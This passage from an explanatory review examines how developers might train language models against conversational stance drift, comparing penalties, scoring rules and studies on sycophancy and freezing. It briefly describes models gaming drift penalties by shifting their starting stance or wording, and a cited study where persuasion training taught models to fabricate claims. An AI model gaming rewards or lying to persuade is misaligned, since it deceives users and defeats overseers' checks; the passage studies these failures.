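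A one-sided penalty can also cause retreat when measurements are noisy. A model that doesn't move will sometimes seem to have hardened and be penalized, but it gets no offsetting bonus when it seems to have retreated. Retreating a little makes the penalty less likely. If the error in the measured shift has a standard deviation of 0.1 and c is 1, the model settles at a shift of about −0.06 instead of zero.

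Tuning the strength of a linear penalty has a similar limit, because the value of a differs between questions. With c = 0.2, the model still hardens by 0.1 where a is 0.3, does not shift where a is 0.2, and retreats by 0.1 where a is 0.1.

### Penalising an average

Developers could instead penalise the average shift across a batch of questions, for example by subtracting c/2 times its square. If a is +0.2 on half the questions and −0.2 on the other half, the average shift is already zero, so the penalty has no effect however large c is. Every stance still moves by 0.2.

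The penalty can even make the model retreat on questions where it would otherwise harden. Suppose a is 0.3 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the rest, so that without a penalty the model hardens on all of them, by 0.2 on average. With c = 9, the directed mean shift falls to 0.02, but the model still hardens by 0.12 where a is 0.3 and retreats by 0.08 where a is 0.1, so the mean absolute shift is still 0.10. Penalising the *raw* mean shift would be worse, because it is zero for model A even though that model hardens on every question.

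One advantage of penalizing the average directed shift is that, in a large batch, the penalty hardly affects a model that learns correctly. This follows from the Martingale property, by which a Bayesian's shifts average zero before the evidence is known. Squared and absolute penalties, by contrast, discourage every change of mind, including justified ones.

All these penalties share a loophole, because they depend on the difference between two stances and training can change both. A model that used to go from +0.2 to +0.6 can avoid the penalty by starting at +0.6 and staying there, so that its first answer already takes the hardened position. Developers can prevent this by measuring the initial stance on a fixed copy of the model from before training. A model might also get past a judge by expressing the same position in vaguer language, much as the booking assistant learned a subtler way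 to avoid bad ratings.

### Anchoring to an answer outside the conversation

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) uses a fixed copy of the model differently. It merges everything the user has said over several turns into one prompt and gives that prompt to the copy. A reply in the conversation gets a higher reward when the copy, given the merged prompt, assigns it a higher probability. The method also rewards correct answers, and it trains on examples where the model answers more accurately from the merged prompt than from the conversation.

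This kind of anchor doesn't require freezing, because the copy is also given the user's evidence. In the bus conversation, it would get all of the user's objections at once but none of the model's replies to them. If the copy put its support at 55, the model would probably get a low reward for ending the conversation at 80. The anchor therefore counteracts the effect that Kumaran and colleagues found, in which a model's own earlier answers raise its confidence.

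However, the reward depends on the reply's wording as well as its stance, so the model might lose reward for a different style. On a question such as free buses, developers also can't check whether the stance from the single prompt is better than the one from the conversation. They would be training the model to be consistent with a copy that may have its own bias.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

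If a question will eventually have an answer, developers can reward accuracy instead of limiting how much the model's position moves. They can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, as a penalty.

Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. A model that reports 0.7 has an expected penalty of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

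If its stance hardens to 0.9 during a conversation without any new evidence, the expected penalty becomes

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

For a true chance p and a reported probability q, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model controls only q, so it minimizes the penalty by reporting q = p. A score for which the honest probability is always the best report is called a *proper scoring rule*. Unlike a penalty on drift, it doesn't discourage changes that evidence justifies. If new evidence raises the true chance to 0.9, reporting 0.9 is best.

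Small changes to the scoring rule can remove this benefit. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between report and outcome instead of its square. If the outcome has a 0.7 chance of happening, the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1, so this reward would push the model towards complete certainty. A reward based only on whether the model picked the right side is the same for reports of 0.7 and 0.9, so hardening doesn't lower it.

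The Brier score's signal is also noisy. When the event happens, as it does 70 per cent of the time, the overconfident model scores better than the honest one by 0.08. Otherwise it scores worse by 0.32. The honest model does better by 0.04 on average, but it takes about 84 independent questions for this advantage to reach twice its standard error.

### Comparing beliefs with a computed posterior

If developers can calculate the probability supported by the evidence, they can remove this noise by comparing the model's belief with that probability instead of with the outcome. In the BayesBench coin example, where the correct probability of heads was about 0.73, a model that reports 0.9 could receive a penalty of (0.9 − 0.73)², or about 0.03, whatever the next flip shows.

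Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, built rewards on this idea for models that search for a hidden answer. In one task, a model has to find a red cylinder under one of four cups. It has lifted cups 1 and 3 and found nothing, so the cylinder must be under cup 2 or cup 4, each with probability one half. The model writes down which cups it considers possible, then either lifts another cup or answers.

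The simulator can list every possible arrangement and work out which ones fit what the model has seen, so it can score the stated belief. At this point, "cups 2, 4" scores −0.07, "all" scores −2.64 and "cup 4" scores −9.92. "Cup 4" scores just as low even if the cylinder is there, because the evidence doesn't yet rule out cup 2. A reward based on the outcome would give full credit for a lucky guess of cup 4.

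In the main version, however, the reward depends only on the action, not on the stated belief. Sin and colleagues compute how a player who knew the correct probabilities would act, and reward the model more for actions this player would be likely to choose. Lifting cup 2 scores 0, and answering "cup 4" scores −7.42. This training improved the accuracy of three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters by an average of 17.1 percentage points across three benchmarks.

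The models also became much less likely to answer too early. Before training, they answered on 3 to 68 per cent of turns when the evidence was insufficient and they still listed several possibilities. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2 per cent of such turns.

Rewarding only the stated belief didn't help. One model's accuracy was 24.6 per cent on new games of the kind used in training, compared with 24.5 per cent without training, and 19.7 per cent on household robot tasks, compared with 34.0 per cent without training. Adding the belief score to the action score made the stated beliefs more accurate in the games for two of the three models. In the larger of these two, the share of turns with exactly the right list rose from 45.5 to 69.9 per cent, but accuracy fell from 31.1 to 27.9 per cent. Training a model to state better beliefs may therefore not make it act on them. Geng and colleagues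 similarly found that persuasion changed GPT-5's stated choices more often than its actions.

### Why value questions rarely allow either reward

The Brier score needs an outcome, which a value question such as whether buses should be free doesn't have. A computed posterior needs even more: a list of the possible answers, a starting probability for each, and the probability of seeing each piece of evidence if that answer were correct. Nobody can say how likely a user would be to mention pedestrians if free buses were the right policy.

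Developers can use these rewards for factual claims within a value question. A model could estimate the probability that passenger numbers will rise by at least a fifth in the year after fares end, and receive a Brier score when the figures come out. Waiting a year is impractical in training, but developers could use past trials whose results the model hasn't seen. This would discourage overconfidence about the effects of free buses. It wouldn't train the model to weigh those effects, so its support for free buses could still rise from 60 to 80 while its factual predictions stayed accurate.

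Written criteria for a good answer can help with the rest, for instance by requiring the model to address the user's strongest objection. But people must agree on how to apply them, and Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists using shared criteria agreed poorly when rating model responses. They still use preference-based rewards for this kind of task because some aspects of quality are hard to write down. Those rewards don't specify how far a model's support for free buses should move during a conversation.

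## Does training against drift remove it or reverse it?

A developer might train the model from the bus conversation so that its support for free buses no longer climbs from 60 to 80. The training *removes* the drift if the model's support ends roughly where it began when a discussion brings no new evidence, but still changes when the user offers good evidence. It *reverses* the drift if support falls by about as much as it used to rise, and it *freezes* the model if support doesn't change even when the user offers good evidence.

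Suppose that before this training, the model hardens by 0.2 in every conversation on the scale from −1 to +1, and good evidence moves it another 0.3 in the direction the evidence points. Positive numbers in the table mean movement further towards the model's initial side.

| Training result | No evidence | Good evidence for the model's side | Good evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
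| Removal | 0 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Reversal | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Freezing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If evidence for and against the model's side is equally common, the directed mean shift across the last two columns is +0.2 before training, −0.2 after a reversal, and zero after removal or freezing. The absolute shift is zero after freezing and 0.3 in every other row. The directed shift therefore can't distinguish removal from freezing. The absolute shift can, but it doesn't separate removal from reversal. The Martingale Score can't detect freezing either, because a model that never updates scores zero, as a perfect Bayesian would. An experimenter therefore needs both shifts, measured in conversations with and without good evidence, and a control without discussion to measure the noise floor.

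Most of the relevant training studies record only whether a model changes its answer to a question with a known correct answer. If training makes a model keep its right answers under pressure but also ignore corrections of its wrong ones, it has made the model resist changing its answers in general. If the model keeps its right answers and still accepts corrections, the result is consistent with training having removed the hardening. But counts of changed answers can't show whether training removed the hardening or reversed it.

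### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model under different rewards, have each copy talk to a simulated human for several turns, and measure the directed and absolute shifts. No published study seems to have done this, although a developer may have run one internally. The reversal calculated earlier for a linear penalty is therefore only a prediction.

The closest tool is TruthSeekingGym, an open-source framework for testing and training models. According to *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, the post that introduced it, the framework can check whether a model's belief updates satisfy the Martingale property and train models on the same signals it uses for evaluation. But the post reports no results, and its list of reasoning methods includes chain of thought and self-debate but not conversations with a user.

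Kim and colleagues propose training directly towards the Martingale property. Because the drift they found faded after about five answers, they want to teach a model to give the settled probabilities straight away. They call this *Martingale amortization* and prove that it limits violations of the property if the model is flexible enough to learn the pattern. But a frozen model would satisfy the property too, so the proof doesn't rule out freezing.

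*BeliefShift* (2026) proposes, as future work, a training objective that penalises drift when there is no evidence and rewards revision when there is. None of the simple penalties on drift could do both. The paper's benchmark tests how well models track a *user's* changing beliefs over several sessions. GPT-4o followed real changes of mind accurately but drifted with the user when there was no evidence, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the drift but missed real changes.

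Researchers can already run the missing experiment by extending the setup in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3 models for changing a simulated receiver's beliefs. The receivers' beliefs moved more as training went on, but the models also learned to lie. With stubborn receivers, one model went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Its rate of using false information reached nearly 1 with a stubborn receiver, compared with 0.73 with a neutral one, so the choice of simulated human affects what a model learns. Because the reward and the main measure concern the receiver's beliefs, researchers studying entrenchment would also have to ask the persuader for its own stance before and after each game.

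### Training a model only to resist

The clearest example of freezing comes from Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions about safety and about professional subjects such as law and health. Three successive messages then argued for a plausible wrong answer if the model had answered correctly, or for the right answer if it hadn't. They asked the question again after each message, but left these checks out of the conversation.

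The messages used six persuasion techniques, including statistics, expert endorsements and emotional appeals, and a seventh version only repeated the claim. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the messages in advance, so they couldn't be tailored to the tested model's replies.

Tan and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation. In the "resist" version, the better response in each pair refuted a misleading message and kept the right answer. The "holistic" version added pairs where the better response accepted a valid correction. The researchers also prompted the untrained model to be cautious, accept correct information and not be swayed by information that might be wrong. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed after three messages, on questions the trained versions had not seen.

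| Version | Knowledge: right answer given up | Knowledge: correction accepted | Safety: right answer given up | Safety: correction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.65 | 98.74 | 94.16 | 71.65 |
| Cautious prompt | 94.77 | 98.60 | 81.05 | 87.34 |
| Resist training | 6.57 | 14.35 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| Holistic training | 73.54 | 89.44 | 13.98 | 70.33 |

On safety questions, resist training almost completely stopped the model from changing its answers. The published percentages imply that it got 47 of 472 test questions wrong at first. Testing each of those 47 with seven kinds of message gives 329 conversations in which someone argued for the right answer, and the model accepted it in only 4. More resist training data made the model more resistant to misleading messages and less open to corrections.

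The comparison with the original model isn't quite fair, because training also raised the share of safety questions answered correctly at first from 72 to 90 per cent. The questions the model still got wrong may be the ones where it was hardest to correct. But the holistic version got a similar number wrong, 52, and accepted 70 per cent of the corrections, so harder questions probably don't explain the freezing.

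Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a milder form of the same problem in several models. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. After the model answered, the user either suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", or provided a note with evidence for the right one. They presented the same note both as a reference and as something the user thinks.

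Training the two Llama models and the Gemma model to keep right answers under pressure made them give way less often on all four question sets. But in nine of the twelve pairings of model and question set, it also made them less likely to correct a wrong answer after seeing at least one of the two forms of the reference note. The most extreme case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where the rate of giving way fell by 32.9 percentage points and the rate of accepting the note fell by 53.7. Some of the other drops in acceptance were small enough to be noise, such as a 1.2-point drop for the smaller Llama model on one dataset.

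One-sided training doesn't always have this side effect. When the same Llama-3.1 model answered questions about little-known people and works, it gave way 41.9 points less often and accepted the note 9.6 points more often. A study that counts changed answers would show this pattern if training removed drift rather than reversing it.

Ma and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models and found that the components that make a model give way overlap substantially with those that make it accept evidence. Training that suppresses one behaviour can therefore easily suppress the other. They tried to separate the two by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, but this helped only modestly and not in every model.

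### Rewarding resistance and correction together

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, holistic training avoided freezing and came close to the ideal on safety questions. There, the model gave up 14 per cent of its right answers instead of 94 per cent, and accepted corrections about as often as before. On knowledge questions, it still gave up 74 per cent of its right answers.

The difference may arise because misleading and corrective messages look alike. Both begin by stating what the correct answer "actually" is, and both use the same persuasion techniques. The training rewards opposite responses to them, so the model has to identify the right answer. That is probably harder for a difficult physics question than for a question where one option is plainly safer than the others. Tan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

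A model can accept a correction without responding to evidence. One of the seven kinds of message gave no reason, so a model that accepted it was deferring to the user. Before training, the open-weight models in the study accepted 84 per cent of corrections that only repeated the claim and 83 per cent of those with supporting facts. To show that training preserves a response to evidence, the experimenters would need to report these two rates separately for the trained models.

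Averaging the results into one score could lead a developer to choose the frozen resist version. If half of all users argued for the right answer and half for a wrong one, the resist version would average 89.8 per cent accuracy on safety questions and the holistic version 86.6 per cent. The resist version scores higher there because its first answers are usually right, so it rarely needs correcting. On knowledge questions, where both versions often start out wrong, the holistic version would average 51.7 per cent and the resist version 39.8 per cent.

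Ma and colleagues also tried training on both kinds of example. The freezing on the fact-checking dataset disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B still gave way 26.4 points less often than before training, but now accepted the reference note slightly more often. In 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, though, the two abilities failed to improve together. Using both kinds of example therefore helps but doesn't guarantee that training removes drift.

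The length of a model's replies affects how strongly giving way to pressure is linked to correcting its own mistakes. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), when a model has no room to finish reasoning, the two behave like a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. With room to reason, they become separate tendencies, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. Some of the freezing in short-answer tests might therefore come from the format, so a developer should repeat these tests with full-length replies before concluding that a model has frozen.

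*Room to Reconsider* also recommends checking whether objections raise or lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly. If it corrects half of its wrong answers after an objection, it gains 10 points, but it loses more than that if it also abandons more than one in eight of its right answers.

### A surer model can look frozen

A model can keep its answer because the user's message has little effect on it, or because it was very sure to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two with a measure based on answer probabilities:

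gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The gap measures how strongly the model favors its original answer over the suggested one, and the push measures how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a suggestion lowers the log-odds of the model's own answer by 1.5. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.60, it falls to 0.25 and the model changes its answer. A starting probability of 0.95 falls only to 0.81, and 0.99 falls to 0.96. The absolute shifts are 0.35, 0.14 and 0.03, although the model gives the suggestion the same weight each time. Training that only made first answers more certain would therefore reduce the absolute shift and could look like either removal or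 freezing.

Ordinary training can make a model's answers harder to change. Yao and colleagues compared 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from raw text predictors to finished assistants. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up 2 to 20 times as large, without a matching gain in accuracy. A single suggestion placed before the question often changed the trained models' answers less than the raw models', even though it pushed the trained models at least as hard. A large lead makes wrong answers harder to correct, as well as making right answers harder to change with a bad suggestion.

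The resist-trained Llama model may have stopped changing its answers because it became surer of them, or because it stopped giving weight to what users write. In the first case, a reward for calibrated probabilities might let its answers change again. In the second, a developer would need to train it on good and bad arguments. Tan and colleagues recorded the probability of the chosen answer for the untrained models, but they compared the trained versions only on accuracy and changed answers. Measuring how much a user's message sways the model before and after training, on questions where it was equally sure, would show which of the two happened.

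Certainty protects an answer much less in a conversation. The trained models adopted a wrong suggestion on 12 to 52 per cent of the questions they could answer correctly when "I think the answer is X" came before the question, and on 61 to 100 per cent when it came as a reply to their answer. For most of them, how certain they had been of the answer made little difference. The exception was the assistant version of Qwen2.5, which switched on nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its most certain ones.

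Preference training can make a model more or less likely to abandon a right answer when the user objects without giving a reason. It made this less likely among the versions of Tülu 3, a model built on Llama, while each stage of OLMo-2's training made it more likely. Neither training process was aimed at drift, and the conversations had only two turns, so these results don't show that training removes, reverses or freezes drift. They do show that a developer can't predict the effect from the type of training alone.

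Some models stick to their earlier reasoning even without training against drift. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* reports that models given information over several turns often kept following their earlier reasoning, even when the user explicitly corrected it. An absolute penalty on changes in position could make this worse, since these models already change too little.

### Improvements that don't carry over

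In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) give a reason to doubt that making a model more consistent in one respect will make it more stable in general. They used reinforcement learning to make a small Gemma 4 model argue better about moral dilemmas, hoping that its moral judgement would improve too.

The training used 156 dilemmas from classic novels, and a logic solver checked that no action could satisfy both duties in each conflict. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and wrote eight answers for each. It then compared every pair of answers itself, in both orders, and chose the better argument. Each answer's reward depended on how it did in these comparisons, with a penalty for length.

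On separate tests, the trained model gave more consistent and more decisive answers. In ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, compared with 14.3 per cent before training. The share of its advice that was indirect or hedged fell from 25.5 to 6.2 per cent.

Other measures stayed the same or got worse. When people described a personal conflict, the model sided with whichever party was telling the story in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before. It accepted the user's framing of a problem in 7.5 per cent of cases, up from 5.2 per cent, and a larger judge model confirmed the increase. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

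The model's improved consistency didn't extend to judging arguments. When it compared arguments written by people, swapping their order changed its preference in 38.5 per cent of cases after training, up from 29.9 per cent before.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues did not train against drift or measure stances over a conversation, so their results don't show drift being removed, reversed or frozen. They also ran each version of the training only once, though all three showed the same split between consistency and judgement. But training like this could make drift look smaller than it is, in two ways.

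First, if the order of the options varies between the measurements before and after a conversation, a model that is less sensitive to that order has a lower noise floor. Its absolute shift would then fall after training even if conversations affected it as much as before. An experimenter therefore has to repeat the no-discussion control after training instead of reusing the earlier one.

Second, the trained model used far more words like "must" and "should". If a judge model wrongly scores this firmer wording as a stronger stance, it would place the first answer closer to the end of the scale, leaving less room for later scores to show hardening.

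*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tests more broadly whether improvements carry over. It breaks truth-seeking down into seven failures to avoid, including confirmation bias, inconsistent beliefs and repeating conventional wisdom. It measures confirmation bias with the Martingale property, as He and colleagues do. The experimenters trained models on one measure and tested them on others, or on different kinds of question. In about half of these tests, the training did not help or made the results worse.

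Only two combinations significantly improved a measure other than the one used in training, both on the same kind of questions as in training. On forecasting questions, for example, training for accuracy also made the model's beliefs more consistent with each other. Neither combination involved the Martingale property, so the study provides no evidence that training for another virtue reliably reduces entrenchment. Its summary of results doesn't include a Martingale Score for each trained model, and the study is presented as a starting point rather than as conclusive.

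Two rewards worked well separately. One scored a model's forecasts with the Brier score, and training on it made the model's probabilities better calibrated and better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. The other, for questions without a known answer, counted how many considerations from a human-written answer the model mentioned. Training on that reward made the model better at thinking of considerations, though not obviously better at weighing them.

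When the experimenters trained a model first to think of more considerations and then to turn them into accurate probabilities, it performed poorly. This matters for training against drift because a model that discusses free buses needs both to come up with arguments on each side and to judge how much they should change its position.

Rewards for correct answers may reduce entrenchment in a model's own reasoning. In He and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek R1 had a significantly lower tendency to entrench than the other models, which were all similar. DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, largely on problems with checkable answers, starting from the same base model as V3. This is only a hint, because R1 and V3 differ in more than that reward and the experiment didn't involve a user.

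### Has anyone seen a reversal?

None of these studies shows that training turned hardening into an equally large retreat. The result that looks most like a reversal comes from a change to a prompt. Liu and colleagues added two reflection steps to their test of whether a model recognises the stance that another copy of itself was assigned to argue.

The extra steps barely changed overall accuracy, but they changed the type of error. When the assigned stance was "agree", fewer texts came across as too strongly in favour, and the share that came across as against rose from 0.076 to 0.252. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the extra steps did almost nothing. Measuring only the absolute shift can hide a reversal in the same way. This experiment, however, involved no training and no conversation, and the model was expressing an assigned stance rather than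 its own.

Training can also have the opposite of its intended effect without causing a reversal. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to resist pressure, it gave way more often on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 percentage points. It had rarely given way before training, so there was little room for improvement. A reversal would require the model to harden before training and retreat afterwards, whereas this model already gave way sometimes before training.

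### How to run the missing test

Experimenters could test the earlier prediction that a strong linear penalty causes a reversal and a squared one doesn't by training copies of a model that hardens in conversation. One copy would get a linear penalty, another a squared penalty, and a third a reward that takes evidence into account. They should repeat the training with several strengths of penalty, and train another copy for the same amount of time without any reward related to drift.

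After training, each copy would discuss the same questions with a simulated human not used in training. Some conversations would contain no new evidence, and others would contain good evidence for or against the model's side. The arguments should have similar wording and length in every conversation, so that the model can't identify good evidence by its style.

The experimenters also need to check whether training changed the model's starting position. Fine-tuning can move it, as the Mixtral experiment on climate opinions showed, and a model that now starts from the position it used to harden into could show no shift during a conversation. Reporting the shift from both the original model's starting position and the trained model's own would reveal this.

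Finally, each version needs several training runs, because chance affects what a model learns. Suppose the directed shift has a standard deviation of 0.08 across runs with the same reward. If the true average is zero, a single run will show a retreat of 0.1 or more about one time in ten. An average of −0.1 across five runs would be much stronger evidence of a retreat, because the standard error would be 0.08/√5, or about 0.036, putting the average nearly three standard errors below zero.
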